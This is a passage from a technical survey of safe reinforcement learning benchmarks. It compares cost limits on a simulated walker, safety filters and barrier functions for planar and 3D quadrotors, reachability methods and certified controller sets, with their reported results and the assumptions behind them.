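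SL-SAC updates the multiplier λ using the worst recent episodes instead of the average. Suppose nine of the last ten episodes had no violations and the tenth had 200. The average is 20, so the ordinary method would lower λ. The worst tenth averages 200, so a method using only that tenth would raise λ sharply. Keswani and colleagues report only average costs for the walker, so their results do not show how bad its worst episodes were.

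SL-SAC's return is about 200 points lower than TRPO's with the Lagrangian method in OmniSafe, although its cost is also lower. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different kinds of algorithm and testing procedures. Still, newer methods have little room to stand out by return on this task, because a much older method already reaches 96 per cent of the score for walking at the speed limit.

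Belouadah and colleagues tested their algorithm, CSPO, on the other five robots but not on the walker. CSPO adds an extra penalty as soon as the cost exceeds the limit, without waiting for λ to grow. To avoid overshooting, it weakens this penalty where a small change in the policy would change the cost a lot.

The hopper's reward has the same form as the walker's, so a hopper that moves exactly at its speed limit earns about 1,740 points. CSPO earned 1,692, while PPO with the Lagrangian method earned 607. On the half-cheetah, CSPO earned 2,008 points, fewer than the 2,871 for FOCOPS.

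Belouadah and colleagues also propose measures that are more informative than final scores, because two algorithms with equal final scores can differ widely on them. One is the share of training rounds, after the first 30 per cent of training, in which the average cost exceeds the limit. Another is the number of rounds a method needs to get back under the limit.

### What the speed limit leaves out

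Nothing in the simulation becomes dangerous at the threshold of 2.3415 m/s. The threshold was 1.7075 m/s in version 0 of the task. Version 1 raised it by 37 per cent and lowered the humanoid's by 40 per cent. Such changes would need a physical explanation if the thresholds were based on a danger. They also make scores from the two versions incomparable, because walking exactly at the old limit earns only about 2,708 points.

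The cost also doesn't depend on how far the walker exceeds the limit, so a policy that is already over it incurs no extra cost for going faster. A step at 2.35 m/s incurs the same cost as a step at 5 m/s, although the walker has about four and a half times as much kinetic energy at the higher speed.

The cost function does not count falls, which is a more serious omission for a walking robot. A fall even prevents further violations, because it ends the episode. A policy that walks at 2.3 m/s for four seconds and then falls earns about 1,650 points per episode and records no violations, even if it falls every time. The walker does lose the reward for the remaining time, but the cost was kept separate so that safety would not have to be part of the reward.

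Because the task limits average cost, a policy can also meet the limit despite some bad episodes. Tetteh and Fleming found only mild ones for a Lagrangian method on the walker, but OmniSafe's results on the humanoid suggest that this may not generalise. There, TRPO with the Lagrangian method had an average cost of 59.6 with a spread of 117.4. Costs cannot be negative, so such a large spread means that a few results were far worse than the rest.

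The task probably also has the old friction fault, because Safety-Gymnasium builds its speed-limit tasks on version 4 of the MuJoCo robots, in which the walker's left foot grips about twice as well as its right. The task's version history lists new speed thresholds but no correction to the feet. The fault affects all algorithms equally, but it is another reason not to treat the learned gaits as realistic.

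A designer could solve this problem without any safe-learning method. If the reward stopped increasing at 2.3415 m/s, an ordinary algorithm would not be rewarded for going faster. A fixed penalty should also work, and its weight is easy to calculate here, despite Ray and colleagues' objection that nobody can choose it beforehand. A penalty of 10 points per violating step would outweigh the extra reward for speed, even for the 10.4 m/s gait that random search found. The remaining risk is that such a large penalty might discourage the fast, clumsy lunges from which a gait develops early in training.

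### Why researchers use it anyway

The task's main strength is that it isolates the conflict between reward and cost. The reward encourages the walker to speed up while the cost encourages it to slow down, with few other complications. The policy's observations include the walker's speed, so it does not have to infer whether the walker is over the limit. Every episode starts from nearly the same pose, so chance affects the results less than in navigation tasks, where the layout changes. Ji and colleagues found that training fluctuated much more on those navigation tasks.

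The walker task is also useful because the best return a policy can achieve within the cost limit is known. On most safety tasks it is unknown, so a low score may reflect either a weak algorithm or a demanding limit. On the walker, a method that earns 2,000 points within the limit has clearly missed a better solution. The task is therefore a good check that an implementation of a safe-learning method works, but a poor way to rank the methods that pass.

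### Limits on joints and posture

A different walker has constraints that are closer to mechanical damage. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues added four to the DeepMind Control Suite's walker:

- **Joint angle.** Every joint has to stay between a lower and an upper limit.
- **Joint velocity.** The fastest joint has to stay below a maximum speed.
- **Upright torso.** The torso must not tip past horizontal.
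- **Dangerous fall.** A second condition on the torso's orientation is meant to detect harmful falls.

These constraints are meant to stop the robot from harming itself. A setting between 0 and 1 controls how strict they are, so researchers can measure how violations increase as the constraints tighten. The simulator can also include the constraints in the policy's observations.

These constraints conflict with the reward less directly than a speed limit does. The Control Suite caps its reward for speed, so the policy gains nothing by exceeding the required minimum. It could still break the joint limits, for example by swinging its legs violently to reach that speed. Episodes also continue after a fall, so a walker lying on the ground can keep adding violations, whereas in the speed-limit task a fall ends the episode and no more violations are counted.

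Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained ordinary algorithms that ignored these constraints, and counted the violations over the course of training and at each point within an episode. They did not compare safe-learning methods in this experiment. The violations were unevenly spread over time. On a simpler task, in which a cart swings up a pole, they were more frequent while the cart moved back and forth. A single total per episode, like the one reported for the speed-limit task, would not show this pattern.

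With a small change, the speed-limit task could also penalize falls. If the simulator added a cost of 1 for every step left in the episode when the walker fell, a fall halfway through a 1,000-step episode would add 500. Under the usual limit of 25 per episode on average, a policy could then fall halfway through at most one episode in twenty, and only if it never broke the speed limit.

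## A planar quadrotor with limits on state and input

The walker's speed limit allowed violations as long as their average stayed low. Two benchmarks with a drone that moves only in a vertical plane use stricter limits, which apply at every step. In safe-control-gym, Yuan and colleagues compare controllers that use the drone's equations with policies that learn without them. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) place a checker between the policy and the drone, and prove that the drone stays within its limits as long as their model of it is correct.

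### Limits at every step

Yuan and colleagues write each limit as a function c that must never be positive:

c(x, u) ≤ 0 at every step

Here x is the state (position, velocity, pitch and pitch rate) and u is the command, which sets the thrusts of the two rotor pairs. If the drone has to stay below 1.5 metres, then c = z − 1.5, where z is its height. At 1.2 metres, c is −0.3 and the drone has 30 centimetres to spare. At 1.6 metres, c is 0.1 and the drone is 10 centimetres over the limit. A limit on thrust has the same form, and a single limit can also combine state and command. Unlike the walker's cost, which was always 0 or 1, c shows how close the drone is to the limit or how far beyond it. The simulator reports these values at each step, but the controller has to keep the drone within the limits.

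A planar drone can break a limit on tilt quickly. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026), which trains PPO and SAC on a similar drone, points out that the drone's moment of inertia is four orders of magnitude smaller than its mass. Suppose the rotors are 3 centimetres from the centre, and random exploration adds enough thrust on one side to accelerate the drone upward at 0.1 m/s². The same thrust gives the drone an angular acceleration of about 30 rad/s². After four steps of 0.05 seconds, the drone has tilted by 34 degrees and barely changed height.

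### The supplied model and the disturbances

Safe-control-gym supplies the equations of motion, the objective and the limits as formulas, as well as letting a program send commands and observe the results, which is all an ordinary learning task allows. A controller can differentiate these formulas to calculate how a small change in thrust would alter the flight. The supplied model does not have to be accurate, so researchers can test how well a controller performs when the model has the wrong mass or moment of inertia.

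The suite can also randomise the drone's start state, mass and moment of inertia. It can add noise, a sudden lasting shift or a brief pulse to the commands or state readings, and apply outside forces such as wind to the drone.

Yuan and colleagues compare several kinds of controller:

- **Linear feedback.** The controller multiplies each error in the state by a fixed number and adds the results to the hovering thrust. It calculates these numbers from a simplified model that is accurate only near a chosen state.
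- **MPC with a learned correction (GP-MPC).** The controller plans a short flight with the supplied model, applies the first command and plans again. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, learns how the real motion differs from the predictions. The planner then keeps further from the limits where it is less certain. If the limit is 1.5 metres and the margin of error is 0.1, it plans to stay below 1.4.
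- **PPO and SAC.** Neither uses the supplied model or has a built-in way to respect the limits.
- **PPO with a safety layer.** Before training, additional networks learn roughly how commands affect the limits. The layer then replaces any command that it predicts will break a limit with the nearest one that it predicts will not.

### A thousand seconds of flight

In the tracking task, the drone follows a circle with a radius of one metre. Yuan and colleagues describe the parameters of the model given to GP-MPC as "overestimated by 150%", which could mean 1.5 or 2.5 times the true values. Even with these errors, GP-MPC was accurate enough before learning any correction that PPO and SAC needed around 1,000 simulated seconds of data to match it. GP-MPC reached its best performance with a tenth of that data or less. PPO eventually matched GP-MPC on the drone, but with much more data.

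A thousand seconds is about 17 minutes of flight. According to the suite's current documentation by Yuan and colleagues, the drone simulation runs at about eight to nine times real time, so collecting the data takes roughly two minutes on a laptop. A physical drone would have to fly for the full 17 minutes under a policy that is still being trained.

The figure of 1,000 seconds is approximate, because Yuan and colleagues did not search for the best settings. They note that larger batches of data make PPO's training steadier, especially on the drone. Even after training, both learned policies oscillated slowly around the path. Linear feedback also had fairly large errors, because its simplified model is inaccurate during fast manoeuvres.

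### A path that leaves the allowed region

In another test, as with the walker, the objective rewards the drone for breaking a limit, because the path it is told to follow crosses that limit. If the path is the one-metre circle and a wall stands 0.8 metres from its centre, about a fifth of each lap lies beyond the wall. A good controller has to leave the path, stay on the permitted side of the wall and then rejoin the path.

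GP-MPC stayed within the limits by following the path somewhat less accurately. A linear MPC controller with the same limits and the same kind of inaccurate model did worse, probably because it mispredicted where its commands would take the drone. PPO with a safety layer reduced violations but did not eliminate them, and it had trouble following the path while respecting the limits. Yuan and colleagues plot the flight paths but give no violation counts, so the test does not measure how much the controllers differ in safety.

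The paper's other safety results come from a cart that balances a pole, and they may not hold for the drone. On the cart, GP-MPC and a filter based on a control barrier function reduced constraint violations with far less data than PPO with a safety layer, although all three performed similarly after training. A policy trained against deliberately harmful disturbances to its commands performed well when the commands were noisy, but less well when the pole's length changed. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a thesis on the same suite, treats constraint satisfaction, robustness and transfer as separate measures of safety.

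Since the 2021 paper, the suite has gained a 3D drone. In one example, a conventional PID controller flies it in a figure-eight. The documentation's reinforcement learning example for the drone still uses the 2D version. Yuan and colleagues released version 1.0.0 in October 2024.

### Safety filters and the barrier condition

A safety filter is separate from the policy whose commands it corrects, so engineers can add one to a policy they do not trust.

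One type of filter uses MPC to search for a sequence of commands whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's. The sequence must respect every limit and bring the drone to a region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the filter finds no such sequence, it follows the rest of the last sequence it found.

The other common type uses a control barrier function (CBF), written h. Its value is positive inside the safe region, zero at the edge and negative outside. In its simplest form, the filter allows only commands that satisfy

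dh/dt ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. The drone may approach the edge of the safe region, but it has to slow its approach as it gets closer.

Suppose a level drone may climb at no more than 2 m/s. Let h = 2 − v, where v is its climbing speed, and let α be 2 per second. Since h falls as fast as v rises, the condition limits upward acceleration to 2 × (2 − v):

- At 1.5 m/s, the limit is 1 m/s². If the policy asks for 3 m/s², the filter lowers the thrust until the acceleration is 1 m/s².
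- At 2 m/s, the drone may not accelerate upwards at all.
- At 2.1 m/s, perhaps after a gust, it has to slow down by at least 0.2 m/s².

Limits on position are harder to write this way. A change in thrust alters the acceleration at once, but the position only later. To determine which commands are safe, the function must therefore include the drone's speed as well as its distance to the wall and, for a sideways limit, its tilt. Krasowski and colleagues note that suitable functions are not easy to find. Once engineers have one, the filter can run quickly because thrust enters the drone's equations linearly, which makes finding the closest permitted command a standard quadratic optimisation problem.

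### Three ways to change an unsafe command

In Krasowski and colleagues' task, the drone has to hover one metre up while random disturbances accelerate it by up to 0.1 m/s² in each direction. The policy sets the total thrust and a tilt command between −15 and 15 degrees. The equations include a stabiliser that brings the drone to a steady tilt proportional to the command, so the policy does not have to balance individual rotors as it does in safe-control-gym.

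The checker uses a control-invariant set computed beforehand for the drone. It accepts a command only if the drone will still be in that set at the next step under every disturbance within the bounds. It may reject some safe commands, but it never accepts an unsafe one if the model is correct.

Suppose that, for a given thrust, the checker accepts tilt commands between −6 and 6 degrees, and the policy proposes 12. The three methods, which the paper names after "action", the usual term for a command, work as follows:

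- **Action replacement** discards the 12 and substitutes a safe command that need not resemble it. This can be a random choice from the safe range, such as −2 degrees, or the output of a backup controller.
- **Action projection** picks the closest safe command, which is 6 degrees.
- **Action masking** shrinks the policy's whole range to fit the safe one. Every command is multiplied by 6/15, so 12 degrees becomes 4.8.

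If the policy had proposed 5 degrees, which is already safe, replacement and projection would have left it unchanged, but masking would have reduced it to 2.

This form of masking requires the safe range to have the same centre as the full range. A drone drifting right near the edge of its safe set might have safe commands from −15 to 3 degrees. The largest centred range is then −3 to 3, which excludes the strong leftward tilts that would stop the drift. Projection often moves the drone towards the edge of the safe set, where few safe commands remain at the next step, and small numerical errors can leave the optimisation without a solution.

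Stolz, Krasowski and colleagues (2024), in *Excluding the Irrelevant*, found that the original mask does not suit a 2D drone whose policy sets the two thrusts separately. For example, if only nearly equal thrusts are safe, the safe commands form a narrow diagonal strip, and a rectangle aligned with the axes covers little of it. The researchers developed masks that fit such shapes. On their hovering task, 28 per cent of possible commands were safe on average. Policies trained with the new masks scored between −0.26 and −0.23, compared with −0.25 for random replacement, so the more complicated masks had little effect on final performance.

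### Results on the hovering task

Krasowski and colleagues trained five learning algorithms for 200,000 steps with ten seeds each. The table shows the three that output continuous commands. "Replacement" means a random safe command, and the intervention rate is the share of commands that the method changed.

| Algorithm | No protection: reward, violation rate | Replacement: reward, intervention rate | Projection: reward, intervention rate |
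|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −0.86, 94% | −0.39, 23% | −0.31, 47% |
| TD3 | −0.90, 95% | −0.19, 12% | −0.25, 26% |
| SAC | −0.88, 96% | −0.15, 5% | −0.20, 52% |

Every protected policy had a violation rate of zero. Rewards closer to zero are better. The paper's formula gives between 0 and 1 point per step, so the negative scores are probably per-step averages with 1 subtracted. If so, a score of −0.9 would mean the drone spent most of its time far from the target.

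The unprotected policies therefore never learned the task. Their violation rates show that a policy that cannot hover also leaves the safe set, and a drone that leaves early and never returns breaks the limit at almost every step. These results do not measure how often an unprotected policy that had learned the task would break the limits.

A version of PPO that chooses from a short list of commands shows more clearly how much protection can lower the reward. It scored −0.11 without protection, while the best protected variant scored the same and the others scored between −0.13 and −0.44. So protection greatly improved the reward when the original algorithm was failing, and usually lowered it when the algorithm was already doing well.

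Replacement had the highest average reward across all five algorithms, although projection did better with continuous PPO. Masking varied most. It scored −0.16 with TD3, better than either of the other methods in the table, but −0.43 with continuous PPO.

### Policies that depend on the filter

With projection, the filter was still changing about half of SAC's commands after training. The policy was safe only in combination with the filter. Someone who removed the filter after training, perhaps to save computing time, would have no reason to expect zero violations.

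Training does little to discourage unsafe commands, because when the policy outputs one, the filter executes a safe command instead and the policy receives the reward for that safe command. Krasowski and colleagues tested subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the filter intervened. For continuous PPO with random replacement, this reduced the intervention rate from 23 to 10 per cent and improved the reward from −0.39 to −0.28. Interventions fell from 46 to 2 per cent for the short-list version of PPO with projection, but only from 52 to 49 per cent for SAC with projection.

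Ray and colleagues objected to reward penalties partly because a badly chosen weight can lead to unsafe behaviour. That objection is weaker here because the filter blocks unsafe commands whatever the weight is. A poor choice lowers reward or leaves the policy dependent on the filter, but it does not cause violations.

Another option is to train the policy on the command the filter actually executed. This suits algorithms that can learn from stored experience, but PPO is designed to learn from data generated by its current policy. With random replacement, continuous PPO trained this way still needed correction on 86 per cent of steps.

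### Whether the comparisons are fair

GP-MPC starts with the form of the drone's equations, even if the numbers in them are wrong, whereas PPO starts with random weights. Comparing them is reasonable for an engineer choosing a drone controller, because the equations of flight are well known and the engineer can decide whether to use them. But it is a lopsided comparison of how efficiently the two methods learn, and Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's advantage largely to its prior model.

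PPO also had an advantage, because it trained on a simulated drone with the true parameters, while GP-MPC had to correct a wrong model. In most real projects, the training data also come from a simulator, so someone has to write down the equations before a "model-free" algorithm can train. A fairer test would first train PPO in a simulator built from the same wrong model, then count how many seconds of data each method needs from the drone with the true parameters.

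Data efficiency also doesn't measure how much computation a controller needs in flight. GP-MPC solves an optimisation problem at every step, while a trained policy only evaluates a small network. On the cart, Yuan and colleagues ran GP-MPC at a lower control frequency to save computing time, which may have made it more sensitive to noisy commands.

In the work by Krasowski and colleagues, the protected policies benefit from a model that the unprotected ones lack. The drop in violations from about 95 per cent to zero is therefore due to a correct model and a checker. PPO, TD3 and SAC could not have achieved it by learning better from the same reward. Comparing replacement, projection and masking is fairer because all three use the same safe set, although masking can use only part of the safe range.

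### When the model is wrong

The proof covers the drone's model plus any disturbance of up to 0.1 m/s² in each direction. If the real drone is 1 per cent heavier than the model (a third of a gram for a 33-gram Crazyflie), the thrust that should hold its altitude lets it accelerate downwards at 0.097 m/s², almost the entire bound. If it is 5 per cent heavier, it accelerates at 0.47 m/s², more than four times the bound.

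Simplifying the equations also causes errors. Krasowski and colleagues linearise them around hovering, which means treating the effects of small changes as proportional to their size. A steady tilt command of 15 degrees tilts their drone by about 12 degrees. At that tilt, hovering thrust no longer supports the drone's full weight, so the drone accelerates downwards at about 0.2 m/s². The linear equations omit this acceleration, which is twice the disturbance bound. A proof for the linearised drone therefore does not necessarily cover a drone that follows the original equations.

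When an error exceeds the bound, the filter keeps approving commands even though some of its predictions may be wrong, and the method described here gives no warning. The drone does not necessarily crash, but it can leave the safe set and reach a state in which the checker cannot verify any command.

Engineers can allow for larger errors by increasing the disturbance bound, but this shrinks the safe set and makes the filter intervene more often. They can also estimate the bound from recorded flights, although the recordings may not include the worst gust. A Gaussian process can learn the errors instead, but Krasowski and colleagues point out that this alone does not give a hard guarantee. The guarantee also requires a known bound on the error in the measured state, so a drone that finds its position with a camera needs evidence that the camera system stays within that bound.

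A learned policy without a filter also depends on the model in its training simulator. Kunapuli and colleagues trained one policy in a simulator without motor delay or motor limits, then tested it with both. Its average position error was 86 centimetres, compared with 16 for a policy trained with those effects. A conventional geometric controller was much less sensitive, with corresponding errors of 23 and 18 centimetres. Neither controller came with a bound on the model errors it could tolerate. The proof by Krasowski and colleagues states one, and an engineer can partly check that a drone is within it by weighing the drone before take-off.

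## A 3D quadrotor that must stay below a ceiling

Krasowski and colleagues computed their drone's safe set before training, which was practical because the drone moved in a plane and tilted only slightly. A drone that flies a loop in three dimensions has too many possible states for most such calculations. In *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, Yun, Li and Azizan (2026) instead simulate a safe return flight at every step and allow only commands that keep such a return possible.

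### A loop that passes through the ceiling

The drone's state consists of ten numbers: three for position, three for velocity and four for attitude. The policy sets the total thrust and the turn rate about each of three axes 50 times a second. Thrust can reach four times the drone's weight, and each turn rate can reach 18 radians per second. In the simulation, both take effect immediately, and there is no air resistance.

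The drone has to follow a vertical circle with a radius of 1.5 metres, centred 2 metres above the ground. It starts at the bottom at 4.5 m/s, and the episode ends after one lap, about 2.1 seconds later. At that speed, staying on the circle takes an acceleration of 4.5²/1.5 = 13.5 m/s² towards the centre. At the top of the loop, gravity provides 9.8 m/s² of this. The rotors have to provide the rest by pushing the drone downwards, so it must be upside down.

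The top of the circle is at 3.5 metres and the ceiling is at 3, so slightly more than a quarter of the path is out of bounds. The reward penalises errors in position, velocity and attitude, but does not depend on the ceiling. The reward therefore conflicts directly with the constraint, as it does with the walker's speed limit.

For any point of the path above the ceiling, the nearest permitted point is directly below it, at a height of 3 metres. A drone that was always at the nearest permitted point would have a root-mean-square position error of about 0.19 metres over the lap, the lowest possible for any policy that respects the ceiling. A real drone will do worse because it cannot turn the sharp corners where the circle meets the ceiling.

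### Below the ceiling but unable to stay there

Suppose an upright drone is 0.4 metres below the ceiling and rising at 4.5 m/s. Its rotors can only push it further up, so the best it can do is cut the thrust and turn over. At 18 radians per second, a quarter turn takes 0.0873 seconds. In that time the drone rises

4.5 × 0.0873 − ½ × 9.81 × 0.0873² ≈ 0.36 m

and gravity slows it only to 3.6 m/s. It now has about 4 centimetres left. Even if full thrust could push it straight down from that moment, thrust and gravity together would need another 14 centimetres to stop it. The drone started within the limit and was already certain to break it.

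The drone has to keep turning until its thrust points downwards, and the full manoeuvre takes about 0.57 metres. Turning about two axes at once shortens this to 0.48 metres, which is still too far.

A control-invariant set leaves out such states because no allowed commands can keep the drone below the ceiling once it is in one. Whether a state belongs to the set depends on the drone's orientation as well as its height and speed. A drone at the same height and speed that is already upside down can stop within 0.21 metres, so its state is in the set.

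Reachability analysis can compute the largest such set by working backwards from the forbidden states to find and exclude every state that leads to them whatever the controller does. The classical method stores a value for each cell of a grid. If each of ten state variables were divided into 100 intervals, the grid would have 10²⁰ cells.

### Keeping a way back

Yun and colleagues' method starts from a small certified region around a hover at 2 metres. A standard linear controller holds the drone steady inside this region without reaching the limits on thrust or turn rate. The region's highest point is 2.49 metres, well below the ceiling.

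They then train a backup policy to bring the drone back to this region. The reward is 0.99^N if the drone arrives after N steps without crossing the ceiling, and zero otherwise. The reward is 0.61 for arriving after one second and 0.37 after two, so the policy learns to return quickly.

The backup policy is a neural network, and nobody has to prove anything about it in advance. Before each command, the computer simulates two seconds of backup flight from the drone's current state. The state counts as safe if

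- the simulated drone stays below 3 metres throughout, and
- it is inside the certified region at the end.

The states that pass this test form a control-invariant set, because after flying one step of the return, the drone can still fly the rest and then switch to the hover controller. A poor backup policy makes the set smaller, but it cannot make an unsafe state pass.

The last part is a projection layer between the task policy and the drone. The simulated return consists of 101 predicted heights, 0.02 seconds apart. For each height, the layer calculates how the current command would change the gap below the ceiling. It then applies the barrier condition from the planar drone, which lets the gap shrink by at most four times its size per second. For example, if the return would pass 10 centimetres below the ceiling at some point, the command may reduce that gap at no more than 0.4 m/s. A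 further condition keeps the end of the return inside the certified region. The layer then picks the permitted command closest to the policy's command.

From any state in the set, the backup policy's command meets all these conditions, so the layer always has at least one command to choose. The conditions are linear in the command, and on a data-centre graphics processor the calculation takes 0.62 of the 20 milliseconds available.

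The task policy trains with the layer in place. The training algorithm can differentiate through it to compute how a change in the policy's output would change the command the drone executes. In the planar experiments, by contrast, the filter replaced unsafe commands and the policy learned little about avoiding them.

A backup policy that can recover from more states gives the task policy more freedom. Yun and colleagues compared their learned backup policy with a hand-designed recovery controller on states relevant to the loop. The hand-designed controller returned safely from 60 per cent of these states and the learned policy from 84 per cent. For states just below the ceiling, the figures were 35.5 and 69.3 per cent respectively.

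Nobody knows how much of the largest possible set the learned backup covers for the looping drone. That set could be computed on a grid for a simulated ground vehicle with only three state variables. With a three-second return, the method covered 98 per cent of the vehicle's set at the one speed checked.

### Results over 10,000 episodes

Yun and colleagues trained each method with ten seeds and ran 1,000 test episodes per seed. In the table, "worst seed" is the share of safe episodes for the least safe of the ten policies. The position error is the average over the seeds, excluding the highest and lowest quarter.

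| Method | Safe episodes | Worst seed | Largest overshoot | Position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 70.0% | 0% | 2.41 m | 10.62 m |
| SAC, Lagrangian | 58.6% | 0% | 1.79 m | 1.94 m |
| SAC, low penalty | 47.3% | 0% | 0.62 m | 1.00 m |
| SAC, high penalty | 99.9% | 99.8% | 0.004 m | 1.14 m |
| CBF-RL | 100% | 100% | 0 | 3.71 m |
| Model predictive shielding | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.99 m |
| New method, hand-designed backup | 100% | 100% | 0 | 1.34 m |
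| New method, learned backup | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.59 m |

CBF-RL uses a filter based on a control barrier function during both training and flight. Model predictive shielding switches to a backup policy whenever the task policy's next command would make a safe return impossible.

CPO and the Lagrangian method had a cost limit of zero, which in principle allows no violations. But with each method, at least one seed produced a policy that crossed the ceiling in all 1,000 episodes.

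CPO's safe episodes may not have been good flights either. The task has no limit at ground level, so a drone that switched off its motors at the start would fall about 22 metres, never touch the ceiling and count as safe. Its position error would be about 12 metres, close to CPO's 10.6. Some of the difference between methods may also come from their starting policies. The new method and the penalty versions of SAC started with a policy that could already fly the loop, but the paper doesn't mention one for CPO or the Lagrangian method.

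The high-penalty version of SAC, which lost 1,000 points for every violating step, did surprisingly well. It crossed the ceiling in about one episode in a thousand, never by more than 4 millimetres, and had a lower position error than CBF-RL, shielding and the new method with a hand-designed backup. On this test alone, it would be a reasonable choice. But with a penalty of 1 point, more than half the episodes were unsafe, which supports Ray and colleagues' objection to penalties. A test of only 100 episodes would also probably have missed the high-penalty version's rare violations.

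CBF-RL's perfect record in tests does not prove that it will always keep the drone below the ceiling. Its barrier condition for the ceiling involves only thrust, so the filter cannot flip the drone to keep it below the ceiling. The researchers also clipped the filter's commands to the drone's limits, and a clipped command may no longer satisfy the condition. In the tests, the drone also strayed 3.7 metres from a path only 3 metres across.

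The new method's average error of 0.59 metres is about three times the geometric minimum of 0.19 metres. It is unclear how much of the gap a better policy could close, because the minimum doesn't account for how fast a drone can turn.

All 10,000 episodes began within 10 centimetres of the same point in each direction, so they give little evidence of how any of the policies would behave from other starting points. For the new method, the proof covers some of those other points, because it applies to every state from which the simulated return succeeds.

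### How much ten dimensions prove

The paper presents the loop as evidence that the method scales to ten state variables, where earlier methods with proofs struggle. But staying below the ceiling is easier than a task that depends on all ten, because without air resistance the drone's horizontal position and speed don't affect whether it can stay below 3 metres. Only its height, climbing speed and thrust direction do, and a specialist could compute the largest control-invariant set for those on an ordinary grid.

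In a second experiment, which is stronger evidence, Yun and colleagues added walls one metre to either side of the loop's centre, so that the path crosses three boundaries and horizontal movement matters too. All 10,000 episodes were safe, with a position error of 0.74 metres. Each decision took about a third longer. However, the researchers had to design a new certified region and retrain both policies, so the drone cannot account for a new wall in mid-flight.

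### Without the layer, and with it added afterwards

To find out what the projection layer contributes, Yun and colleagues tested the most accurate of their ten policies with and without it. They also added the layer to that policy's starting point, an ordinary loop-following policy. They ran each combination for 1,000 episodes.

| Policy | Safe episodes | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Trained and flown with the layer | 100% | 0.50 m |
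| Trained with the layer, flown without it | 0% | 0.84 m |
| Trained without the layer, flown with it | 100% | about 0.91 m |

Without the layer, the policy crossed the ceiling in every episode, by 0.49 metres on average. The path itself rises 0.5 metres above the ceiling. The network had evidently learned to output actions that would roughly follow the forbidden path, and to rely on the layer to correct them. SAC came to depend on projection in the same way in the planar experiments.

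The third row shows that the layer is enough for safety by itself, since it kept the loop-following policy below the ceiling even though that policy was trained without one. Training with the layer then reduced the position error by 45 per cent. Separating safety from task performance is useful for certification, because engineers can retrain or replace the task policy without redoing the safety argument, as long as the layer, the backup policy and the drone stay the same.

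### What the proof takes for granted

The largest assumption is that the drone moves exactly as the equations predict. The layer's simulated return uses the same equations as the simulator that tests it, and the proof doesn't account for wind, motor delay or errors in the measured state. Krasowski and colleagues did allow for small disturbances. Kaufmann and colleagues added a delay of 20 milliseconds to their altered simulator. With that delay, a drone climbing at 4.5 m/s would rise 9 centimetres before it reacted, so a return flight that clears the ceiling by 5 centimetres in the simulation would hit it. Yun and colleagues leave uncertain dynamics and hardware tests to future work.

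The proof also covers only permitted start states. The researchers drew start positions at random and kept those from which the simulated return succeeded. This condition is reasonable because no controller can save the rising drone in the example above. But the learned backup also failed from 31 per cent of the test states just below the ceiling. If a gust pushed the drone into one of those states, the guarantee would no longer hold, even if a better backup could have saved the drone.

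The third assumption is that the control rate is fast enough. The layer sets a command and the drone holds it for 0.02 seconds, during which it can turn up to 21 degrees. The theory shows that a fast enough rate keeps the drone safe between commands too, but the paper does not calculate what rate this drone needs. The tests check the height only at each step, but a drone that is below the ceiling at two successive steps can exceed it by at most 2.5 millimetres in between, which is negligible for this task. A larger concern is that the limit applies to the drone's centre, so an engineer would have to lower the limit by the length of an arm and propeller.

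Model predictive shielding also relies on a simulated safe return, but it broke the limits in 2.2 per cent of episodes on the ground vehicle, once by 0.67 metres. The vehicle received 20 commands per second. Yun and colleagues think rapid switching between the two policies caused the violations.

A theorem guarantees that the linear controller works on the drone's full equations if the certified region is small enough. The researchers give figures showing that the region they chose lies below the ceiling and within the command limits, but none showing that it is small enough for the controller to work on the full equations.

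### Learning the reachable states of a drone at a gate

Neural networks can also approximate reachability analysis without a grid. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, train one to predict how close the system will come to failure if the controller does its best and disturbances do their worst. The exact value obeys

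V(x, k) = min( ℓ(x), max_u min_d V(x′, k + 1) )

where ℓ(x) is the current distance from failure, u the command, d the disturbance and x′ the next state. If V is positive, the controller can avoid failure until the final step. Training starts at the final step, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards. In an emergency, the best command usually sets each control to one of its extremes. The algorithm therefore tries the upper and lower limit of each control and keeps the one that leads to the better value.

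In one test, a drone with 13 state variables must fly through an opening in an endless wall while keeping its speed and turn rates within limits. The learned policy succeeded from 4.8 per cent of random starting states. Feng and colleagues explain that no controller could succeed from most of these states, because gravity soon pushes the drone past its vertical speed limit. A carefully tuned planning controller succeeded in only 2.1 per cent of cases, which supports this explanation but does not show how many of the other states a perfect controller could save.

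The network's predictions may be wrong, so a second step tests them on random samples. This step certified a region covering 3.65 per cent of the state space, in which at most 1 per cent of states lead to a violation. That bound holds with extremely high confidence, but because it allows some violations, it is a far weaker guarantee than the one for the looping drone. However, the method accounts for hostile disturbances, which the ceiling proof does not.

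### Controllers that cannot leave a safe region

Another approach restricts what the policy can choose, so that no filter is necessary. In *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), the policy does not command the rotors. Every 0.1 seconds it picks one of 81 hover controllers, which differ in how strongly they react to errors. All 81 share one certificate, a function

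V(z) = zᵀPz

where z lists the drone's tracking errors and P is a fixed matrix. V acts like a measure of distance from the target flight. At the edge of the safe region, every one of the controllers stops V from growing, so the drone stays inside whichever it uses and however often the policy switches. Even random choices during training are safe.

The controllers must share one function. The group's earlier paper, *Learning over Forward-Invariant Policy Classes* (Tsai, Zahed and colleagues, 2026), gave each controller its own function, which proves that each controller is safe if the drone keeps using it. But a controller can reduce the value of its own function while increasing the value of another's, so a policy that alternates between two safe controllers might still drive the drone outwards.

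The practical gain from learning was small. The learned policy had an average hover error of 10.9 millimetres, compared with 13.3 millimetres when always using the middle controller. Both were safe in every test that had no disturbances.

The difference was larger in tests with a 60-millisecond sensor delay, which the certificate does not cover. Policies using the certified controllers stayed safe in every run, while one using a set of controllers without a shared certificate stayed safe in only 2 per cent. The certificate may not be the reason, and Tsai and colleagues do not claim that it is. The second set also included controllers that react more strongly, and these tend to overshoot when measurements are outdated. With a delay of 100 milliseconds, every policy failed.

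This approach could not fly the loop because the certificate applies to errors around a gentle path, and the equations behind it break down when the drone pitches to 90 degrees.

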